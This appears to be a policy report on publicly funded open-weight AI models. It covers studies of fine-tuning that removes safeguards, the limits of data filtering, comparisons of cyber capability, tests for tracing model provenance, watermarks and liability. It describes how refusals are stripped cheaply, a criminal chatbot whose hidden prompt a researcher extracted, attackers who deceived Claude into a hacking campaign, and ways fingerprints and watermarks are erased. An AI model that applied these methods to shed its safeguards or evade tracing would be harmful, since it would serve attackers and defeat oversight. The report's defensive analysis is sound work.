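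Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams test them, even the best defences fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert summary of the field, repeats that figure. Casper and colleagues add that even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need to spend only tens of dollars to remove it, and the work might take only a few minutes.

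Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one rather than make it themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of such models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some models hardly need their safeguards removed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

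Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of hosted models if the host sells access to it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of a model on OpenAI's service. It concludes that restricting weights blocks only one way to weaken safeguards. This is a good reason not to assume that hosted access is safe, although a host can still test or delete the altered copy.

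### Tampering with 21 models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest test so far in *TamperBench*. They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, seven that imitate an attacker and two that imitate a firm fine-tuning a model on harmless data. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

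The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model's general ability fell by no more than 10 per cent. When they attacked one model, Qwen3-8B, as hard as they could, its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model agrees to anything but knows little that would help a criminal, so counting these attacks as successes would have made the results misleading.

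Even with that limit, at least one method raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 when released, so tampering did not cause all of the harmfulness.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with published defences against tampering. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2 per cent of the training examples were harmful. On one model, a carefully tuned defence cut the score after this weaker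 attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect a firm whose training data contains a few bad examples, but they would not stop a determined attacker.

Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the models governments are paying for. In preliminary tests, a model with 32 billion weights scored up to 0.88 for harmfulness and one with 70 billion scored 0.93, so size alone gave no protection. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. However, the harmfulness score doesn't measure whether the answers would work, and a small model can give a convincing answer that is wrong.

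### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

To find out what a model can do without its safeguards, a developer has to remove them and test the model. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests, which they ran at OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make other copies as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

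OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not raise the model to "High" capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm, and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The altered biology model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the threshold, by one point on one of four internal benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It was generally somewhat better than the other open models. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1.

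Wallace and colleagues tampered with gpt-oss but not with the open models they compared it with. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the test probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

OpenAI also judged its own product, and Petropoulos and colleagues object that it used its own framework without outside oversight. They also object that comparing a release with existing models makes the standard shift as new models appear, and add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Developers' views may be changing, since the framework that the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI treats such tests as a necessary step before an open release. A small national developer might struggle to pay for them. A public institute could run them instead if it received the model in time, though South Korea's institute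 did not.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it, which should be much harder than undoing a refusal. This makes filtering the training data the most promising defence for models whose weights will be public.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models by filtering their training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter dropped any document with at least two such terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. In the more lenient version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and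 put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed material. On one version of the test, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other defence tested in the same experiment.

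Needing 10,000 training steps may not deter an attacker who can repeat the training for a few dollars more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data might be the greater obstacle. They used an existing research dataset that, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much effort a real attacker would need.

Filtering also leaves several gaps:

- **Information from outside.** A filtered model can still use dangerous material that someone puts in front of it, such as a scientific paper. Another defence reduced this ability, but none of those tested withstood an attack that also included fine-tuning.
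- **Habits.** Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data. It doesn't reliably prevent abusive language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests.
- **Untested scale.** The models were small and less capable than others of their size. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, so it does not show how well a large model would resist someone with a real plan.

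The result is also in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models and found that an attacker can erase the filtered model's advantage with little effort. A funder should therefore not accept even thorough filtering as proof that a model is safe to publish.

Filtering had no clear effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI had reused the filters from an earlier model and cut several collections of biological text by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, but the two did about equally well. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of the filtering matter. The two models may also have differed in other ways, and half of a large collection may be enough to learn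 from. The result shows that mild filtering achieves little, which doesn't contradict the experiment with stricter filters.

The skills needed for cyberattacks are harder to filter out. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, so much of the same text teaches both attack and defence. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking might also leave the model poor at programming, which is one of the main things firms want it for.

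Filtering has a practical advantage for governments because the developer has to do it before training, when the parties sign the funding agreement. They can therefore agree on what to remove and who will check. The EU would need filters that work in all 24 official languages, because a list of English terms would miss a dangerous document in Polish.

### Measuring what a release adds

Since a determined attacker can probably strip almost any open model, the case for releasing one depends largely on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. To estimate it, testers should compare the funded model without its safeguards with the best model that people can already download, also without its safeguards. If *F* is the funded model's score on some dangerous task and *B* is the best existing score, then the ability that the release adds is

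max(0, *F* − *B*).

An attacker gains nothing from a model if they already have one that is better at every kind of dangerous task. But a model that is mediocre overall may still be the best available at one of them.

The best existing open model is a more useful baseline for judging the risk a new open model adds than the best closed models, which come with filters, logs and account bans. A new open model can be well behind the closed models and still be better than anything an attacker can already download. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers adjust their testing to a model's distance from the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well behind. They also favour comparison with existing models and tools, but find that most evaluations don't do this systematically.

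### How far open models trail closed ones

In its July report, AISI estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the networks, it matched the older Opus 4.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

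The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. On a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

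The testers also used the 32-step company network that British officials had used for OpenAI's model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, whereas UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability.

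Later results show that open models have continued to improve. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model on the group's index of cyber ability. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), Moonshot's newest model performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The American government limited Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to approved organisations in June, and by November anyone could download Moonshot's model.

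| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Closed frontier in AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 on short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 months and just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
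| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 on three simulated networks | 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

These figures come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while open models have become more capable. Closed models have also improved. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved the hardest network it had built by 1 December, and did so in every completed run. Their cyber safeguards were switched off for the test.

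### Where Motif 3 and EUROPA fit

Motif 3 is the strongest model from South Korea's tournament. Kan and colleagues call it the best open model from outside China, comfortably ahead of the leading American ones, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra. That still places it behind the best Chinese models, so its release probably added little to what attackers could already download in July 2026. But this ranking uses general benchmarks, which don't measure what Motif 3 could do in a cyberattack after someone had tampered with it.

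Motif 3 cost so little to train that Kan and colleagues think any major country could afford a model nearly as capable as the best open ones. A government therefore can't assume that the model it funds will be far enough behind them to be safe to release. But if such models are this cheap, other countries and companies can build them too, so withholding the funded one may only delay the spread of its abilities.

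EUROPA's risk is harder to estimate because the model is still only planned. It will have to be very large, but size is a poor guide to ability. The models from Motif and Upstage were less than half the size of those from their larger Korean competitors and scored better on benchmarks. EUROPA's marginal risk will also depend on when it is released, because it would add to the risk of cyberattacks only if it were more capable at them than Kimi K3.1 Pro and any other open models released before it.

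### The case that a trailing model adds little

If a funded model is worse than an existing open model at every dangerous task and no cheaper to run, withholding its weights gives almost no protection, because an attacker would use the better model. Withholding them would also deprive the country's hospitals and small firms of a model that may suit them better than a foreign one, for instance by handling their language well. On this view, a government should reserve its most expensive tests for models close in capability to the best open ones.

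Even open models close to the frontier may have done less harm than some people feared. In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April with warnings about its cyber abilities. More than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected such open models to accelerate existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden collapse.

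A wave of serious software vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", then came to light. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous. He notes that Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. He adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that defenders are using the same tools to fix flaws. The evidence is inconclusive, because it covers only a month and many victims don't report attacks. It is also more relevant to GLM-5.3 than to a less capable model.

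### Small increases can add up

Suppose a government allows a model to be released if it scores no more than two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the best open model scores 20 points higher than the best one did at the start, though every release complied with the rule. Tse and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

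This is a good objection to releases slightly ahead of the open frontier. It doesn't apply in the same way to a model that is behind, because a worse model leaves *B* where it was. But governments might describe a small advance as no advance. A model could also be behind when training starts but ahead when it finishes, for example if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work in the meantime.

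The simplest remedy is to use a fixed limit as well as a comparison, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A model that has become too dangerous would exceed the fixed limit even if another developer had just released one that is nearly as good. A government might still decide that releasing its own model would make no difference, but it would at least have to defend that decision openly.

### A weaker model may be cheaper to run

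An attacker can make up for a model's weaknesses by running it more often. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts would be

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 per cent.

On a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. But an attacker with hundreds of possible targets could try each of them once.

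The price of an attempt therefore matters, and AISI found large differences between models. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network than an older, weaker Anthropic model. An attacker who rents machines might pay more or less than the advertised prices.

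When computing gets cheaper overall, the marginal risk of a model that trails the best open ones doesn't increase, because those better models get cheaper to run too. A funded model could add risk, though, if it is cheaper to run than others of similar ability. That may well be the case, since Japan wants models for robots and the EU asked for a design that can use only part of the network for each input. Testers should therefore compare what each model can do for the same amount of money, say $1,000, as well as in a single attempt.

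### Data that no other developer has

A government can give its chosen developers data that nobody else can buy. South Korea bought books and broadcasts for its teams and also shared some government records with them, according to Kan and colleagues. The large manufacturers behind Japan's Noetra project have their own records. A model trained on such data might be less capable overall than the best open models but still contain dangerous information that no public model contains.

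The filtering experiment gives this worry some support. O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of the training documents, and the models lost most of their knowledge of one subject. If precise knowledge comes from such a small part of the data, a small specialised archive could presumably supply it. The gpt-oss tests suggest there are limits. Wallace and colleagues trained their altered model on expert biological data, including material made specifically to help it find errors in laboratory procedures, and it still did worse at this than human experts.

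Most national data probably would not make a model more dangerous. Korean novels and news broadcasts won't help anyone build a weapon, though a model that writes excellent Korean might help a fraudster. Records of how chemical plants fail, or a government's unpublished list of software vulnerabilities, would be riskier training data. General benchmarks would not reveal what a model had learned from such data, and the usual tests in biology and hacking would not reveal it either if the danger lay in industrial sabotage.

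The funder is well placed to deal with this because it knows what it supplied. It can have specialists review sensitive collections before training and leave out the dangerous parts. If the developer needs those parts for the model's intended job, the testers can compare the finished model with the best open model on tasks from that industry. A model that is well ahead on those tasks needs the same caution as one at the general frontier, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

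## Tracing an incident to a model and a responsible party

Testing before release can only estimate how people might misuse a model. After an incident, investigators have to establish which model was involved, who changed or ran it, and who is responsible for the damage. They may answer one of these questions but not the others. For instance, police might prove that a fraudster used a version of Heron, Larkfield's subsidised model, but never find out who made that version.

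| Question | Evidence when the developer hosts the model | Evidence after it hands over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was involved? | A log of each request and the model that answered it | Files on a seized machine, or tests of the model's answers |
| Who changed or ran it? | Account, payment and network records, and records of any fine-tuning | Invoices for rented machines, upload records, and whatever the user left behind |
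| Who answers for it? | The operator's contract with the customer, and records of how it handled warnings | Licences that may not have stayed with the file, and general law |

### What a host's records can show

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

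Anthropic could also see how the attackers worked, because every request went through its service. At the peak they sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. Claude also read much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

The records were less informative about who ran the campaign. The attackers had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it does not publish its evidence, name any individual or mention payment records. Payment details can lead police to a customer, but a stolen card would lead them to its owner instead.

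Anthropic sells hosted access, so it benefits from showing that its monitoring works. It acknowledges that it can monitor only the use of Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid this monitoring.

### A criminal chatbot built on an open-weight model

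Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite work on language models adapted for crime by Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks. In 2025 he described a chatbot that someone was selling to criminals on Telegram under the name WormGPT. He got it to disclose its hidden instructions, which named Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

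This was good evidence of which model was involved, though a chatbot can be wrong about itself. But Simonovich knew the seller only by a forum name, and Mistral had no logs of what the customers asked and no accounts to ban. Police could have asked Telegram for its records, but a criminal who ran the same model at home would have left no such records.

Investigators sometimes find good evidence without a host's help. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained a copy of his working directory from a machine he was using for the attacks. The directory could have been just as revealing if he had run an open-weight model, but investigators can't count on finding such evidence.

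### Registries of model families

The simplest way to trace a derivative model is to look up its stated origin. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from, and anyone can follow these links back to the original. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Witness Overlap* that this information may be incomplete, inconsistent or missing. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin will leave it out.

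Even honest records can be wrong. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a model that researchers commonly use to study training. The model's documentation said that its developers had trained it on data with duplicates removed, but the test strongly suggested that they had used the version with duplicates.

Developers could make their models easier to trace, but few seem to treat this as part of safety. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for 16 prominent open-weight models, and none mentioned any method for establishing provenance.

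### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the records are missing, investigators can compare the models' behaviour. The test in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers:

1. Send the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word.
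2. Measure how often the two models choose the same next token.
3. Compare the suspect with several unrelated models in the same way.
4. Conclude that it descends from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any of the unrelated ones.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Of the matches it reported, 90 to 95 per cent were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants. The test can miss a descendant that has been heavily fine-tuned, and the researchers did not try it on deliberately disguised models.

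Li and colleagues reran the test on 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones. Their percentages imply that it found 146 of the related pairs and raised one false alarm. That is very good for checking a suspected link between two models. But at that false-alarm rate, a search through a million unrelated models would produce about 400 false matches, so investigators need other evidence to narrow the search first.

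Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can give stronger evidence if the developer has recorded the order of its model's training data. Models memorise passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The tester takes a sample of these passages and checks whether the suspect model tends to assign higher probabilities to the later ones. If the developer shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model can show this pattern only by chance, and the tester can calculate how unlikely that is.

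The researchers tried this test on 41 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, a result that strong would occur by chance at most once in 100 million tries. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had avoided detection but had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also works if the suspect model returns only text, without probabilities.

Developers may not want to disclose their training data, because of copyright claims or competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. A funder could require the developer to deposit that record with a public body before release. This would cost little and require no change to the model.

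### Reconstructing a chain of models

Knowing that two models are related does not establish which came first. Li and colleagues determine the order by comparing both with a third model from the same family. Suppose that two firms fine-tune Heron separately. The changes from Heron to each derivative usually point in unrelated directions. The changes from one derivative to Heron and to the other derivative point partly the same way, because both involve undoing the first derivative's own fine-tuning.

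The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If the firms' changes are equally large and unrelated, the cosine is 0 seen from Heron and

1/√2 ≈ 0.71

seen from either derivative. The test therefore picks the model with the lower value as the parent. It put 95.3 per cent of parent-child pairs in the right order and correctly ordered all five of the longer chains that Li and colleagues tried. It requires the weights of all three models, so it works on a seized file but not on a chatbot that investigators can only question.

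Many derivative models have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect model, sets the closest one aside and repeats until none stands out. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both in 96 per cent of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. The models had at most 3 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues had only 13 chains with three ancestors, too few to test.

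### A false accusation in South Korea

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, accused Upstage, a team in South Korea's national tournament, of deriving its model from a Chinese one. The tournament's rules forbade this. Ko had found that one small group of weights was 96.8 per cent similar in the two models.

The next day Upstage showed its training records at a public session. KoreaTechDesk reports that these included saved versions of the model and a record of its errors falling over time, as they would in a model trained from random weights. Upstage's chief executive said this group of weights looks alike in most language models. Ko apologised on 3 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

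Ko's figure was of little use because he had not compared it with figures for unrelated models, a step that Nikolić and colleagues include in their test. Upstage could answer him within a day because it had kept its records. A funder should require developers to keep such records, because they can clear an innocent developer as well as help to identify a derivative.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model and, ideally, its derivatives. Some fingerprints are patterns already present in the weights. In *SELF* (2025), the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning that badly damaged the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older fingerprints of this kind clearly weakened in some fine-tuned models, while its own stayed almost unchanged.

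A developer can also plant a fingerprint that makes every copy of a model give the same odd reply to a secret prompt. It works like the fingerprints that mark each recipient's copy, except that it is the same in all copies. Investigators who can talk to a suspect chatbot, perhaps by posing as a victim, can then try the prompt.

Researchers disagree about how well planted fingerprints survive. In *DNF* (2026), fine-tuning erased one older kind completely but left another fully intact. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of the second kind unreliable after fine-tuning and said that merging erased it quickly. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two public datasets. Each paper proposes its own method, which gives the researchers a reason to stress the faults of older ones. Before relying on a fingerprint, a funder should have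 someone other than the method's developers test it on the funded model.

Tests can also become less reliable when a model runs inside a product. *CertClaim* (2026) reran five earlier tests of whether a coding service uses the model it claims to use. In one setting, the tests wrongly flagged between 0 and 71 per cent of the honest services. Detecting a substituted model is a different task from proving that one model descends from another, but a prosecutor should still ask whether anyone has tried the test on the kind of product involved in the incident.

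### Watermarks in the output

Fingerprints identify a model, whereas output watermarks identify the text it writes. In a common design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model slightly favour one half. A tester with the key counts how many tokens come from the favoured half. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 such passages.

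Software that adds a watermark to a model's output can work well on a hosted service, but people who run the weights themselves can use different software that leaves the watermark out. Developers have also tried to train watermarks into the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression could make these watermarks undetectable.

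| Method | What the tester needs | Reported result | Effect of further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The model's public page | Depends on the uploader | The next uploader may omit the parent |
| Comparing answers (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and unrelated models | 90–95% of matches correct; 80–90% of descendants found | Heavy changes can hide descent |
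| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The order of the training data and answers from the suspect | Very strong evidence in all but six of 41 cases | Usually survives unless the model gets much worse |
| Third-model comparison (Li and colleagues) | The weights of three related models | 95.3% of pairs in the right order | Works by comparing the changes |
| Planted fingerprint | The secret prompt and a way to send it | Up to 100% recognition | Ranges from no effect to complete erasure |
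| Output watermark | The text and the secret key | Improves with longer text | Often fades if trained into the weights |

### Duties to report an incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty also covers openly licensed models, as Tse and colleagues note.

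The Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A host may learn this from its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model may hear it from a journalist or never learn it at all. A reporting duty therefore produces less information about open-weight models, even if every developer obeys it.

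South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess risks and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The country's subsidised models may not reach that threshold. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Motif 3's estimated $15 million of computing amounts to about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Act gives victims no special right to compensation, so they have to rely on ordinary liability law.

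### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer.

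The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If Pell builds Heron into its hospital software and a defect in Heron injures a patient, Pell is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. The patient can also sue Larkfield, as the maker of a defective component, if Larkfield supplied Heron commercially. If Larkfield instead published Heron as open-source software outside any commercial activity, the patient can sue only Pell.

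It is unclear which of these would apply to a subsidised developer that publishes its weights for free and also sells hosted access to the same model. A domestic-only release would probably not qualify for the exemption, because recipients could not freely pass the software on.

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That might cover a model that breaks into a company's network without being told to, but not obviously one that writes fraudulent messages at a fraudster's request.

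### A fraud four holders down the chain

Suppose Larkfield publishes Heron because its funding agreement requires it to. As in the earlier chain, firm A fine-tunes Heron and firm B merges A's version with another derivative, but this time B publishes the result. An anonymous user removes the remaining refusals and uploads the model under a new name. A gang downloads it, fine-tunes it on genuine letters from a bank and runs it on a rented machine. The model's messages persuade 600 people to transfer a total of 1.2 million euros.

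At first the police have only the 900 messages they collected, which average about 150 tokens each, or 135,000 in all. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a test that checks a suspect's text for phrases from a model's training data, but it gave no clear result even with 640,000 tokens from an unmodified model.

Their other test for text needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the end of the training run several times with the data in a different order. Each repetition of the last 1 per cent of Heron's training would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or $50,000 at the price assumed above. The main experiments used tiny models that wrote children's stories, so the result might not convince a court. The test would also confirm only that Heron was involved, which would not help the police find the gang.

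The police would do better to trace bank transfers, telephone numbers and the invoice for the rented machine, which may lead them to the gang. If they seize the machine, they also get the weights and can use the stronger tests, which should link the file to Heron fairly easily. Reconstructing the whole chain is harder, because the gang's model has at least five ancestors, including both parents of the merged model, and Qiu and colleagues tested no more than two. The model-sharing site's records may identify the anonymous uploader, if that person gave real details.

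If Larkfield had hosted Heron instead, it could have searched its logs for the text of a single message. The search could have revealed the gang's account and messages meant for other people, whom Larkfield could have warned before they paid. But the gang might have avoided Larkfield's service and used another open-weight model.

Even if the police reconstruct the chain, the law gives the victims little help against anyone except the gang. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses like these. Heron is too small for the AI Act's incident duties to apply, and neither A's fine-tuning nor B's merger comes near the one-third threshold for becoming a provider under EU rules. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the uploader knowingly helped the gang. If the victims sued Larkfield for negligence, it could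 argue that it had acted reasonably and that the gang would otherwise have used another model.

### When the developer had to release the model

The funding agreement might not give Larkfield much of a defence in a case that the Product Liability Directive does cover. The Directive excuses a maker if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. But the agreement required Larkfield to publish the model, not to make it defective, and Larkfield accepted the publication term to get the money.

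A fair rule would hold Larkfield responsible for what it controlled. It chose the training data, trained the refusals, tested the model and wrote the documentation. It should be responsible for faults it could reasonably have found before release, and for hiding any bad test results. It had no control over A's fine-tuning, B's merger or the anonymous user's removal of the refusals. A developer that chose to publish its weights could also fairly be held responsible for that decision, but here the funder made the decision.

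The main objection is that Larkfield knew the terms when it applied and could have asked for more money to cover the risk. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that derivatives of Heron lead to successful claims of 500 million euros. The expected cost is 10 million, so the smallest subsidy that would persuade Larkfield to apply rises from 50 million to 60 million. The state would then be paying for the risk indirectly. But if the claims did succeed, the extra 10 million would not compensate many victims, and Larkfield would probably go bankrupt unless it had bought insurance.

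There is a good case for making the funder share the liability, because it insisted on the release and only it could have waived the condition. If officials have a target for releases but bear none of the cost of an incident, they have little reason to accept a delay. However, liability could also make them so cautious that they block releases that would do far more good than harm. Even with shared liability, victims would still have to prove that the funded model was involved.

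One compromise would be to let the developer object before release if results from an outside tester supported the objection. This requirement would make it harder for a developer to use safety as a pretext for withholding the weights. If the funder still insisted on release, it would take over the developer's liability for the kinds of harm described in the objection. Victims could also use the written objection as evidence that the funder had been warned.

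## Sharing rules in publicly funded biotechnology

Biology funders attached sharing rules to public money decades before governments paid for AI models. Some rules require scientists to publish data within a day, while others forbid them to share it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, has rules of both kinds. One of its policies requires scientists to submit genetic data and then limits who can use it.

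### Publishing the human genome within a day

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. David Haussler recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that before the project started, successful scientists kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. In 1991 the project's American funders asked scientists to release their data within six months. In 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed on the Bermuda Principles, which called for the automatic release of any assembled stretch of 1,000 to 2,000 DNA letters or more, if possible within 24 hours.

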